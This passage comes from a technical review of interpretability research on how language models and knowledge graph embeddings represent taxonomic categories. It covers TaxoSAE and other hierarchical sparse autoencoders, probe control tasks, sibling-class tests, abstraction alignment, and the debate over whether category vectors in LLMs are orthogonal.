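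Swaps rarely worked, however, on two-step questions such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?". The correct slot was always active at each step, but swaps succeeded at most 7.9% of the time, compared with at most 2.7% for an ordinary autoencoder. Yang and colleagues attribute the low rate to attention, since the second answer depends on many earlier positions in the text and they edited only one. They also caution that their training produced the one-to-one match between relations and slots, so GPT-2 itself may not organise relations this way.

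*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) takes supervision further by fixing the sparse structure of the concepts in advance and training only a decoder.

### A stack of autoencoders that follows the taxonomy

Neither G-SAE nor AlignSAE links one slot to another, so a "cow" slot could be active while a "mammal" slot is silent. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoSAE*, extend AlignSAE with one autoencoder for each level of a taxonomy. They built two small taxonomies:

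| | Biographical relations | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level | 18 relations, such as birth city and father | 18 animals, such as cow, frog and octopus |
| Middle level | 6 groups, such as place of birth and immediate family | Mammal, bird, amphibian, fish, insect, mollusc |
| Top level | Life places, professional background, social relations | Vertebrate, invertebrate |
| Other half of each question | 20 invented people | 20 properties, such as diet and number of limbs |

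Each taxonomy has 18 × 20 = 360 facts. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 small on each set until it answered every training question correctly. The training data also included questions about the taxonomy itself, such as "Is a cow a mammal?", but no factual questions about the higher categories, such as what mammals eat.

Take the question "How many years does a cow typically live?"

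1. GPT-2 processes the question, and the first autoencoder takes the hidden state at the last token, a vector of 768 numbers.
2. It encodes this vector into 18 animal slots, 20 property slots and 10,000 free units. Training pushes up the slots for "cow" and "typical lifespan". The decoder then reconstructs the hidden state.
3. The second autoencoder encodes that reconstruction, and its target is "mammal".
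4. The third encodes the second one's reconstruction, and its target is "vertebrate".

The question is labeled only with "cow" and "typical lifespan". To get the next target, the method adds up the probabilities of the categories below each candidate and picks the candidate with the largest total. Suppose that early in training the first autoencoder gives eagle 0.40, cow 0.35, antelope 0.15 and bat 0.10. Eagle is the most probable animal, but the three mammals add up to 0.60, so the target is still "mammal". If the second autoencoder then gives mammal 0.7, bird 0.2 and insect 0.1, "vertebrate" has a total of 0.9 and becomes the third target.

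This means people do not have to label the higher levels, but it hardly reduces supervision, because once the first autoencoder gives the right animal more than half of the probability, the target is always that animal's parent in the taxonomy.

### What each loss does

Guo and colleagues test whether they can control GPT-2 by swapping categories. They set the original category's slot to zero and the new one's to a high value, decode the result, and let GPT-2 continue. Replacing cow with eagle in a question about what covers the animal's body should produce "feathers". A middle-level swap edits the second autoencoder instead. This swap counts as correct if GPT-2's top answers include everything that is true of some member of the new category and of no member of the old one.

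The table gives the purpose of each loss and the success of swaps on biographical relations after retraining without it.

| Loss removed | Its purpose | Lowest-level swaps | Middle-level swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.7% | 41.8% |
| Category alignment | Make the right category's slot the most active at each level | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Alignment of the other half | Give the person or property a slot of its own | 60.1% | 42.0% |
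| Decorrelation of the two kinds of slot | Keep the person or property out of the category slots | 80.6% | 37.0% |
| Decorrelation from free units | Keep the category out of the free units | 88.6% | 24.2% |
| Answer prediction | Make the slots predict the answer to the question | 82.0% | 15.2% |

Training uses reconstruction and sparsity losses throughout, and no other losses for the first 100 of its 600 passes over the data. For the answer-prediction loss, a small added network predicts the answer from the slots alone. At the middle level, the network's target for "mammal" is the set of answers that hold for any of the three mammals.

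### The results against chance

The main comparison is with three stacked autoencoders trained without labels. For each category, Guo and colleagues picked the unit whose average activation for that category exceeded its average for every other category by the widest margin. All figures below are percentages. The last column gives the scores for randomly assigned units on swaps and for guessing on the other tests, with relations first and animals second.

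| Test | Relations, TaxoSAE | Relations, selected units | Animals, TaxoSAE | Animals, selected units | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-level swap | 84.7 | 81.8 | 43.6 | 40.5 | 2.2 / 5.3 |
| Middle-level swap | 41.8 | 12.2 | 27.6 | 25.5 | 0.0 / 9.4 |
| Read the lowest-level category | 100.0 | 77.9 | 84.3 | 60.7 | 5.6 / 5.6 |
| Read a middle-level category named in the question | 69.8 | 61.4 | 47.9 | 22.5 | 16.7 / 16.7 |
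| Read a top-level category named in the question | 87.8 | 63.7 | 50.6 | 43.2 | 33.3 / 50.0 |
| Place an unseen category at the middle level | 91.4 | 75.9 | 63.9 | 26.0 | 16.7 / 16.7 |

Three of the four leads in swapping are too small to mean much. On animals, the middle-level lead is 2.1 points, and TaxoSAE's score varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 2.4. On relations, the lowest-level lead is 2.9 points, but TaxoSAE's score there fell by 7.6 points in a separate experiment with a different answer-prediction network, a drop that Guo and colleagues describe as within the variation between runs. Only the middle-level lead on relations is clear. TaxoSAE also beats the strongest baseline there, which combines TaxoSAE's first autoencoder with unsupervised ones above it and scores 16.3%.

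The 50.6% for top-level animal categories is chance level, since there are only two categories and giving the same answer to every question would score 50%. The selected units score below that because a reading counts as wrong unless the most active unit is clearly ahead of the next. The third autoencoder picks the right top-level category 90.3% of the time when the question names an animal, and 86.6% of the time when it names a middle-level category such as "mammal". It fails only when the question uses the word "vertebrate" or "invertebrate". The autoencoders were trained on questions about individual animals, so the slot seems to have learned to recognise vertebrates but not the word "vertebrate".

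The choice of layer matters more than the choice of method in some tests. The animal results come from layer 9. At layer 10, TaxoSAE's score for reading middle-level categories rises from 47.9% to 91.2%, and its score for swapping them rises from 27.6% to 54.5%. Guo and colleagues chose the layer using only its lowest-level scores, so they did not pick it to make the higher-level results look better.

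They repeated the relations experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a newer model with 24 layers. At layer 12, lowest-level swaps succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 44.1% for selected units. Middle-level swaps succeeded 13.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for selected units. Control was better at layers 16 to 18, where the best middle-level score was 36.5%.

### Unseen animals

The strongest evidence comes from 24 animals that were not among the 18, such as pig, owl and squid. An autoencoder this large, like a learned projection, can probably fit even a random grouping of the 18 animals, but that wouldn't help it place a pig correctly. To do that, it has to use what GPT-2 learned about pigs before the fine-tuning.

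TaxoSAE placed the unseen animals in the right middle-level category for 63.9% of questions, nearly four times chance. It placed them in the right top-level category for 76.1%, compared with 56.8% for selected units and 50% for guessing. The first autoencoder cannot output "none of these", so it usually matched an unseen animal to a close relative, such as pig to cow or tuna to salmon. Even when the match was from the wrong middle-level category, the second autoencoder recovered the right category 31.1% of the time.

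For half of the 24 animals, at least 99% of answers were correct, but answers for sparrow, owl, goldfish, cod, ant and slug were often wrong. With only four animals per category, replacing a few of them could change the average considerably.

The higher score on unseen relations is less impressive because some relations share words with their categories. "Birth hospital" belongs under "place of birth" and "death hospital" under "place of death", so a slot that responds to the words "birth" and "death" would get both right. "Advisor" belongs under "education", but TaxoSAE mostly assigned it to "immediate family", probably because the question "Who is X's advisor?" resembles questions about relatives. Repeating the training and testing with a shuffled taxonomy would show how much either result depends on the real categories.

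### Does GPT-2 itself use these categories?

TaxoSAE's encoders and decoders are all linear, apart from added constants, so a chain of them is equivalent to a single such map. The "mammal" slot is therefore a linear probe on GPT-2's original hidden state. Reading it shows only that the category is linearly readable from that state, which a single probe could show without the stack.

A control experiment by Guo and colleagues supports this. They trained a single flat autoencoder with slots for all three levels of relations. It identified middle-level categories correctly 69.3% of the time and top-level ones 91.7% of the time, about as accurately as the stack.

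The flat version was much worse at swaps, with 5.5% success at the lowest level and 18.3% at the middle. Guo and colleagues explain that editing one slot leaves the slots for the other levels on the old category, so the decoded hidden state encodes conflicting categories. That is plausible, but they edited only one level at a time. Changing all three levels together in the flat autoencoder would show whether a stack is necessary or a consistent edit is enough.

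They also report that after a lowest-level swap on relations, the stack's second autoencoder always encoded the new middle-level category, while the flat version never did. Most of this difference comes from how the autoencoders are connected. In the stack, the higher autoencoders encode the edited reconstruction and are trained to map it to the matching parent. In the flat version, changing one slot cannot affect another. Both results describe the autoencoders, and neither involves GPT-2's later layers.

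Part of the middle-level control comes from the answer-prediction loss, which trains each middle-level slot to predict all the answers that belong to its group. GPT-2's fine-tuning had no factual questions about whole groups of relations, such as "employment", so the loss supplies the connection between a group and its answers. Without this loss, middle-level swaps on relations fall from 41.8% to 15.2%, about the level of the unsupervised baselines. Most of TaxoSAE's advantage on these swaps therefore comes from training on the same facts that the test uses. The test still isn't circular, because GPT-2's later layers have to produce the answer and no loss passes through them. But the slots may have learned directions that carry answers well and aren't the ones GPT-2 uses for categories.

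When Guo and colleagues suppressed a category's slot, accuracy fell to 0–2% on that category's questions and stayed at 91–100% on all others. When they suppressed the selected units instead, accuracy on other questions fell as low as 43% for middle-level animal categories. The low accuracy on a category's own questions is by design, because they increased the strength of each edit until that accuracy was 5% or less. The edit replaces a slot's value z with (1 − β)z, where β could go up to 160. At β = 1 the slot is empty, and at β = 160 its value is −159z, a large push in the opposite direction. Wrong answers after such a push don't show that GPT-2 depended on what the slot originally held.

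The second range is more informative, but it also has a simple explanation. The size of the edit is proportional to the slot's value, so if the "cow" slot is close to zero for a question about eagles, even a large β changes little. High accuracy on other questions may only mean that the slot is close to zero when the question is unrelated to its category.

The swaps on relations are also limited because they replace GPT-2's hidden state at the last token with the autoencoder's output, a vector that GPT-2 did not compute. A successful swap shows that the later layers can respond to an edited category. But GPT-2 learned its facts one relation or one animal at a time, and it may well get from "cow" to a lifespan without using "mammal". For animals, Guo and colleagues used a more careful edit, which keeps the original hidden state and adds only the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions.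 Setting the slot to the value it has for real questions about eagles, rather than to the most effective of several preset strengths, would bring the test closer to GPT-2's normal operation.

### Hierarchies without names

Muchane and colleagues build a hierarchy into the autoencoder but do not name its units. Each upper-level unit has its own small autoencoder of 16 or 64 lower units, which runs only when the upper unit is active and keeps at most one lower unit active at a time. They trained the whole system without labels on a billion hidden states that Gemma 2-2B produced from Wikipedia articles in many languages.

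The design reconstructed hidden states as accurately as an ordinary autoencoder that needs four times the computation, and it reduced feature absorption. It also used more consistent units across languages. For the same sentence in English and French, the eight most active units differed by an average of 8.4, compared with 9.8 for an ordinary autoencoder, on a scale from 0 to 16.

Its hierarchy isn't necessarily a taxonomy, because people name the units afterwards from examples. One upper unit stands for the Bay Area and has a lower unit for Stanford, which is in the Bay Area but isn't a kind of Bay Area. The lower units for "airport" include one subcategory, American airports, but also units for the size of airports and the word "airport" itself. TaxoSAE takes its "is a kind of" links from the taxonomy, which prevents this mixture but also means it can't find categories that the taxonomy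 doesn't list.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, show that the rule "active only if the parent is active" can also pair unrelated units. Under this rule, a unit for time words such as "weekdays" and "morning" counted as a parent of a unit for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time unit happened to be weakly active on those words too. The rule can make a unit that is active on a fifth of all tokens the parent of almost any other unit.

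Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a probe to find the direction of the child's category, and both the parent's and the child's decoder vectors must align with it. Their autoencoder keeps the strict rule about activity and encourages the alignment through its reconstruction loss, in which each level has to improve on the reconstruction from the levels above it. TaxoSAE has no such rule. Its loss encourages "mammal" to be active whenever "cow" is, but an unfamiliar question can still produce "cow" at one level and "bird" at the next.

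## Scoring how well names fit the representation

The same few tests show how well a name fits, whether it comes from a probe, a search over units or a slot fixed before training. The table lists the tests in the order to run them, using a probe for "mammal" as the example. An early failure usually makes the later tests pointless. For example, if the probe can't recognise new mammals, it hardly matters whether it agrees with a probe for "dog".

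| Test | Score | Example | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out members | Average of the share of members accepted and the share of non-members rejected | (46/50 + 45/50)/2 = 0.91 | The probe memorised its training items |
| Held-out subtree | Share accepted from a branch that training left out | 6 of 20 whales = 0.30 | The probe learned the familiar branches, or a trait such as fur |
| Sibling confusion | Share of a sibling category's members accepted | 12 of 40 birds = 0.30 | The probe detects something broader, such as "vertebrate" |
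| Agreement across levels | Of the items accepted as a subcategory, the share also accepted as the category | 54 of 60 items accepted as dogs = 0.90 | The general name fails where a specific one applies |
| Stability | Lowest score over training runs and data sets | Lowest of 0.91, 0.89 and 0.64 = 0.64 | The name fits only one run or one data set |

This probe does very well on the first test, but it misses most whales and labels three in ten birds as mammals. A random test set with few whales and birds would hide both errors.

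### Control tasks

The first test has a loophole when the items are hidden states. The word "dog" has a different hidden state in every sentence, so a random split puts some of these states in the training set and others in the test set. A flexible probe can then do well by memorising a label for each word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how far a probe can get this way. They give each word a random label, the same one in every sentence, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The labels follow no pattern, so the probe has to learn them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. The table shows their results for predicting parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018.

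| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its slight lead is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, a popular way to restrain such probes, did not help, and selectivity with it was 4.1. The control can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

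The design has to change for stored embeddings, because no probe can predict a random label for an entity it has not seen. The random labels have to belong to something that recurs in the test set, such as the lowest categories in a taxonomy. For example, a researcher could assign whole species at random to a made-up group, then test the probe on new animals of the same species. If the probe scores 0.91 for "mammal" and 0.85 for such groups, it may be doing little more than recognising individual species.

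*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control in this way. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed, which happens more often for early positions in the chain. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which removes any advantage from knowing the position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. (The score is the chance that a random success outranks a random failure.)

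A single shuffle may give an unusually high or low result by chance, so *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeats the control ten times and averages the results. For numerical targets it reports 1 − (probe error)/(control error), so a probe error of 20 km and a control error of 50 km give a score of 0.6. Claims about the geometry of a hierarchy need further controls, such as nonsense categories and random vectors.

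A good probe can have low selectivity. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random labels, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. It had the lowest selectivity of the probes compared but did best on the paper's other tests. It probably scored so high on random labels because they depend only on the word's identity, which the hidden states encode.

High selectivity also doesn't establish that a representation encodes a category, because a highly selective "mammal" probe may still rely on fur. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, which is too strong a conclusion for categories.

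### Sibling classes in knowledge graphs

Embeddings learned from knowledge graphs often fail to separate sibling classes. In *Do Embeddings Actually Capture Knowledge Graph Semantics?*, Jain, Kalo and colleagues (2021) tried to sort entities into classes at three levels, using vectors from six embedding methods, including TransE. The top-level classes were person, organisation, body of water and product. One second-level task separated artists, politicians, scientists, officeholders and writers, and one third-level task separated ten kinds of scientist. They used four clustering methods and three types of classifier, and tested the classifiers on a held-out 20% of entities.

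All the classifiers did very well at the top level. Scores fell at the second level and again at the third, where F1 for kinds of scientist dropped below 20%. Guessing among ten equally common classes would give roughly 10%. Clustering did worse overall, even though Jain and colleagues supplied the correct number of clusters.

They also ran SDType, a simple method that uses no embeddings and predicts an entity's class from the relations it takes part in. At the third level it was competitive with the embeddings, which they read as strong evidence against the embeddings. But their own explanation suggests that the data is at least as responsible. Entities in different top-level classes take part in different relations, but physicists and biologists both have a birthplace and a citizenship, and the facts that would separate them are rare or missing. Where those facts are missing from the graph,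 an embedding can't recover the distinction. Scores were generally better on the Freebase data, which has 237 relations, than on the YAGO data, which has 37.

*Schema First! Learn Versatile Knowledge Graph Embeddings by Capturing Semantics with MASCHInE* (2023) points out that this study covered only methods that ignore the graph's schema, which describes its classes and relations. Training with the schema made entities of the same class cluster more, especially on YAGO data. These embeddings can therefore represent classes, but the clusters are partly imposed, like those from the type penalties described earlier. Jain and colleagues later developed InterpretE, which works around the same weakness by adding classifiers after training.

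### Do the levels agree?

Agreement across levels is hardest to get when the levels aren't defined in advance. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) lists requirements for a hierarchy of autoencoder units and scores each one without labels. Each link in this hierarchy runs from a general unit, the parent, to a more specific one, its child.

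Suppose a "dog" unit is active on 200 of 10,000 images, a "mammal" unit is active on 1,000, and both are active on 150. Activation implication is the share of the child's active images on which the parent is also active. With "dog" as the child and "mammal" as the parent, it is 150/200 = 0.75. With the roles reversed, it is 150/1,000 = 0.15, so "mammal" is the better candidate for parent. The score needs a baseline, because a unit active on 7,500 of the 10,000 images would also reach about 0.75 by chance. The baseline for "mammal" is only 1,000/10,000 = 0.10. The table continues the example.

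| Requirement | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly they activate the unit | Mammal 0.5, dog 0.7 |
| Abstractness | 1 if the child's images are more alike than the parent's, otherwise 0 | 0.7 > 0.5, so 1 |
| Sibling similarity | Average similarity between the children's typical images | Dog, cat and horse: 0.8 |
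| Activation implication | Share of the child's active images on which the parent is active | 150/200 = 0.75 |
| Dominance | Where both are active, share of images on which the parent is at least as strong | 60/150 = 0.40 |
| Refinement | Share of the parent's active images on which any child is active | 700/1,000 = 0.70 |
| Correlation | Rank correlation between the parent's activation and that of its strongest child, wherever a child is active | Parent 4, 3, 2, 1 for child 1, 2, 3, 4: −1 |

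If the 50 images with "dog" but not "mammal" do show dogs, they are cases of feature absorption. Grandien and colleagues call absorption "hard" when the parent is completely inactive, and "soft" when the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger. Dominance and correlation are meant to detect the soft form.

A variation on the earlier example of absorption shows how the soft form can arise. Let an image's vector be m + t·d, where m again stands for "mammal", d for whatever distinguishes dogs, and t for how clearly the image shows a dog. Suppose the dog unit's vector is 0.6m + 0.8d, so that it includes part of the mammal direction. An exact reconstruction then needs a dog activation of 1.25t and a mammal activation of 1 − 0.75t. At t = 0.5 both are 0.625. At t = 1 the dog activation is 1.25 and the mammal activation is only 0.25. At t = 4/3 the mammal activation reaches zero,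 which is the hard form.

### Six autoencoders compared

Grandien and colleagues trained six kinds of autoencoder, with about 6,144 units each, on image vectors from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. One of the six, Muchane and colleagues' H-SAE, has built-in links between parent and child units. For the other five, Grandien and colleagues linked a child to a parent when at least 90% of the child's total activation fell on images that also activated the parent. They used 500,000 images to find the links and another 500,000 to score them.

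| Autoencoder | Structure that training imposes | Units in the hierarchy | Units at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | None; it keeps the 64 most active units | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | Groups of units with different sparsity penalties | 974 | 3 |
| ArchMSAE | Small sets of units that have to reconstruct the vector alone, nested in larger sets | 1,012 | 2 |
| ActMSAE | Reconstruction from the 64 most active units, then from 128, 256 and so on | 3,341 | 1,147 |
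| MP-SAE | Units chosen one at a time to explain what is left over | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | 361 general units with 16 specific units each | 6,137 | 0 |

The 90% rule nearly guarantees high implication, so the other scores are more informative. Even in the plain TopK autoencoder, children were more specific than their parents, and siblings resembled each other. But its parents and children did not match in strength, and an active parent rarely had an active child. EWG-SAE was no better. ArchMSAE reduced hard absorption, but its units were so broad that parents were barely more general than their children.

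ActMSAE came closest to a real hierarchy. Its unit for birds has a unit for chickens below it, with roosters, hens and eggs below that. Angels also appear under birds. Some of the hierarchy's depth may be duplication, though, since about 1,700 units share more than half of the images that activate them with their closest sibling.

H-SAE did worst on meaning. Almost all of its lower units were less specific than the unit above them, because the images that activated them had little in common. For example, the lower units under one unit for kitchens and living rooms had no clear connection to either room. Muchane and colleagues reported much better results with this design on text, using far more training data, so the failure may not carry over to language models.

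Soft absorption persisted in every autoencoder that had a hierarchy to score. Average correlations were above zero, but each autoencoder had many parents whose activation fell as their children's rose. The pattern was similar with two other image encoders, DINOv2 and Gemma 4 E2B, which suggests that autoencoder training is the cause. Grandien and colleagues propose relaxing the sparsity constraint, arguing that a less sparse autoencoder with consistent levels could be more useful than a sparser one without them.

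No score is safe to use alone. With a different rule for drawing links, MP-SAE did produce a hierarchy of about 504 units. Its dominance was high, at 0.94, but its implication was 0.12 and its abstractness 0.03, so nearly every link had its parent and child reversed.

Grandien and colleagues checked their scores against the human-made class hierarchy of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The child class scored as more specific than its parent in 94% of links. This result is partly automatic, because a parent class includes its children's images, so it is usually more varied. They used the class labels as activations, so the check doesn't cover dominance, refinement or correlation.

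### Stability across runs and methods

Training each autoencoder three times gave hierarchies of almost the same size, with a standard deviation of only 19 units for ActMSAE. Hierarchies of the same size can still have different names. Checking whether the names match requires comparing items, such as the members that each run's "mammal" unit accepts or each entity's nearest neighbours. Comparing coordinates doesn't work because two runs can differ by a rotation.

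For ranked lists of neighbours, one suitable score is the rank-biased overlap in its simplest form:

RBO = (1/k) Σ |S₁…d ∩ T₁…d| / d, summed over d from 1 to k.

Here S₁…d and T₁…d are the first d entries of the two lists. If one run ranks Dirac, Pauli and Fermi closest to Einstein and another ranks Pauli, Dirac and Curie, the overlap is (0/1 + 2/2 + 2/3)/3 ≈ 0.56.

Hubert, Paulheim and colleagues (2023) used this score in *Do Similar Entities have Similar Embeddings?* to compare an entity's neighbours in an embedding with the entities whose facts in the graph are most similar to its own. They tested eight embedding methods on six data sets. When they compared the ten nearest neighbours on Freebase data and counted only direct facts, the average overlap ranged from 0.03 to 0.37 depending on the method.

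This confirms the unevenness that Jain and colleagues found and shows that it also depends on the method. For Spanish municipalities in YAGO, the overlap was 0.64 with TransE and 0.24 with RESCAL. For music playlists, it was 0.33 with TransE and 0.63 with TuckER. A claim that "embeddings capture municipalities" therefore needs evidence from more than one method. Accuracy at predicting missing facts cannot replace this test, because its correlation with the overlap varied widely.

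The choice of score also matters. TuckER often had the highest overlap in the study by Hubert and colleagues, but *Schema First! Learn Versatile Knowledge Graph Embeddings by Capturing Semantics with MASCHInE* reports that TuckER's vectors did not cluster by class. An entity can have sensible neighbours even if its class as a whole is scattered over the space.

### Comparing a model's confusions with a taxonomy

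A model's mistakes can also show which categories it treats as similar. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024) takes the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers and adds them up through a taxonomy, so that "flower" gets the sum for poppy, rose, tulip and so on. The "abstraction match" is how much the uncertainty, measured by the entropy H = −Σ p log p, falls from one level of the taxonomy to the next.

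Suppose an image classifier splits its probability 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 among three answers, for an entropy of 0.95. If all three are kinds of tree, "tree" gets a probability of 1 and the entropy falls to 0, so the taxonomy accounts for all the confusion. If the answers are shark, whale and dolphin, "fish" gets 0.6 and "aquatic mammals" 0.4, and the entropy falls only to 0.67, a drop of 29%. If the answers belong to three unrelated groups, the entropy stays at 0.95.

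Boggust and colleagues tested a small image classifier on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 groups. The group "people" resolved 74% of the uncertainty on images of babies, boys, girls, men and women. Most mistakes did not follow the taxonomy. Images where the model's predictions fell within one class or one group made up nearly half of all cases but only 18% of the mistakes. Half of the mistakes came from images where its predictions included at least four unrelated categories.

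They also scored older language models, such as BERT, on occupations and places in WordNet. The larger BERT model gave a higher probability to the listed specific answer for a location, such as "Alberta", than to the listed general one, such as "Canada", in 42% of cases. When they compared all the more specific answers with all the more general ones, the share rose to 97%. The score uses the most probable answer in each set, so a larger set has an advantage, which may explain part of the rise.

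A model may also confuse two categories because their names occur together, even if it doesn't treat their members as alike. The language models mixed up journalists with photographers, who often appear in the same texts, but also lawyers with painters. An expert in the study suspected that such pairs came from the training data.

### Reading a mismatch

If a "mammal" probe keeps rejecting whales, the model may not group whales with other mammals. To check, researchers can add some whales to the training examples, try other layers, and ask the model whether whales are mammals. If the probes still reject new whales and the model also answers wrongly, it probably doesn't group them with mammals. This result means little unless the same procedure, with the same number of examples, succeeds on a category the model has clearly learned.

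The method may instead have missed a category that the model does represent. O'Reilly and colleagues compared classes from different ontologies by the autoencoder units that their descriptions activate in Gemma. With short English descriptions, the similarity scores correlated only 0.09 with the known matches between classes. Averaging the activations for English and French, and keeping only the units active in both, raised the correlation to 0.39. Both tests used the same model and ontologies, so the first result understated what Gemma represents. The gain was much smaller for longer descriptions, from 0.18 to 0.20, and the data contain only 174 known matches.

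A mismatch may also come from a flaw in the taxonomy. CIFAR-100 puts sharks with fish, and whales and dolphins with aquatic mammals, but in images of 32 by 32 pixels all three appear as large grey animals in water. It splits vehicles into "vehicles 1" and "vehicles 2" only because every group had to have five members. Medical coders and classification managers who used Boggust and colleagues' method to examine hospital records came across known faults in the World Health Organization's disease hierarchy, some of which the organisation has since corrected.

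Researchers can test this explanation by having people sort the same items without seeing the taxonomy. People should get the same input as the model, which for CIFAR-100 means the small images. If they group sharks with whales, as the model does, the taxonomy is the outlier, and researchers can score the model again on new images with a category such as "large sea animal". If people follow the taxonomy, the difference lies with the model or the method. For example, ActMSAE grouped swimming pools with billiard tables, which few people would do when sorting photographs. It probably did so because CLIP learned from captions that use the word "pool" for both.

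A model can also represent both groupings at once. Boggust and colleagues look only at the classifier's final probabilities, so confusing sharks with whales doesn't rule out a direction for "mammal" in an earlier layer. A probe on that layer, tested on held-out species, would show whether the distinction can be read from it.

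## Checking whether the geometry mirrors the hierarchy

Most of the scores so far test one category, or one parent and its children. A larger claim, made by Park and colleagues (ICLR 2025), is that the vectors of many categories are arranged like the taxonomy itself. They report that in language models the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the vector from "animal" to "mammal", and that the same holds for hundreds of other WordNet categories. Critics replied that nonsense categories show the same right angles. This objection undermines only some of the evidence.

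### Output vectors and whitening

The study examines the last step of a language model, where it predicts the next token. Gemma-2B turns the text so far into a hidden state λ, and it has an output vector γ(y) of 2,048 numbers for each of about 256,000 tokens. The probability of token y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), so a token is more likely when its vector has a higher dot product with λ.

Before measuring any angles, Park and colleagues whiten the output vectors. They subtract the average vector and rescale the space so that the vectors have equal variance in every direction:

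g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]).

Suppose the standard deviation is 2 on the first coordinate and 0.5 on the second. Whitening halves the first coordinate and doubles the second. The vectors (2, 1) and (4, −0.5), which have a cosine of 0.83, become (1, 2) and (2, −1), which are perpendicular.

The model's predictions stay the same if the hidden states get the opposite rescaling, so we can't use the predictions to determine which angle is right. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, had proposed measuring angles so that two properties that can vary freely, such as the language of the output and the sex of the person it is about, have perpendicular directions. They call such a measure a "causal inner product" and estimate it by whitening.

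### Why "animal" should be perpendicular to the next step

The theorem follows from a strict definition of a category vector:

1. Adding the vector **a** for "animal" to any hidden state must make animal words more likely. It must not change the odds between two animals, or between two words that aren't animals.
2. Adding **a** changes the log odds of token y₁ over token y₀ by **a**·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)). For "dog" and "eagle" this must be zero, so all animal words have the same dot product with **a**. All other words also share one value, and a suitable choice of origin makes that value 0.
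3. The length of **a** is set so that an animal word's dot product with **a** equals ‖**a**‖². Dividing by ‖**a**‖² then gives a projection of 1 for every animal word and 0 for every other word.
4. The vector **m** for "mammal" works the same way. The step **m** − **a** shifts the odds from other animals towards mammals. Adding **a** must leave those odds alone, and under the causal inner product this means that **a**·(**m** − **a**) = 0.

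By similar reasoning, the vector for "animal" and the step from "plant" to "animal" are both perpendicular to the step from "mammal" to "bird". The theorem assumes that such vectors exist, but whether a trained model has them is an empirical question.

### The measurements

Park and colleagues estimated a vector for each of their 593 noun and 364 verb categories with a variant of the discriminant estimator. As a control, they shuffled the output vectors among the words, so that "dog" might get the vector for "France". The table gives the results for nouns in Gemma-2B, and those for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

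| Test | Predicted | Real vectors | Shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection of held-out members onto their category's vector | 1 | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Cosine between sibling categories | Clearly positive | Clearly positive | Near 0 |
| Cosine between a parent and the step to its child, using all words | 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| The same cosine, using a separate random 70% of the words for each category | 0 | Near 0 | About −0.2 |

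They also calculated how adding a vector would change the predictions. Adding the vector from "plant" to "animal", scaled to a standard length, would raise the log odds of animal words over plant words by an average of 5.13, but lower the log odds of reptile words over mammal words by an average of only 0.06.

The changes behind that second average vary widely across pairs of words, with a standard deviation of 1.22. A change of that size multiplies or divides the odds by more than three. The definition requires no change for any pair, so the vector only roughly matches what the theorem describes. The calculation also used the same words that were used to estimate the vectors.

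### The objection from high dimensions

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the right angles are trivial. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For n = 2,048, the standard deviation is 0.022, so nearly any two unrelated vectors will look perpendicular. Whitening strengthens the effect because it shrinks the directions that many vectors share.

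They repeated the animal plots with a list of emotions, with five nonsense categories of around 100 unrelated words each, and with the output vectors of an untrained model, and the right angles appeared every time.

Their clearest argument is an example with six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. Whitening can make the six vectors perpendicular, and we can give each a length of 1. We then invent a hierarchy in which a, b and c are "bleggs" and d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant" and b is a "nant". These categories are meaningless, but the theorem's relations should still hold.

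Golechha and colleagues represent "blegg" by the sum of its members' vectors. The table compares this with the mean.

| Relation that should be 0 | Blegg = a + b + c | Blegg = (a + b + c)/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blegg · (lant − blegg) | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 |
| Blegg · (lant − nant) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 |
| (Blegg − rube) · (lant − nant) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 |

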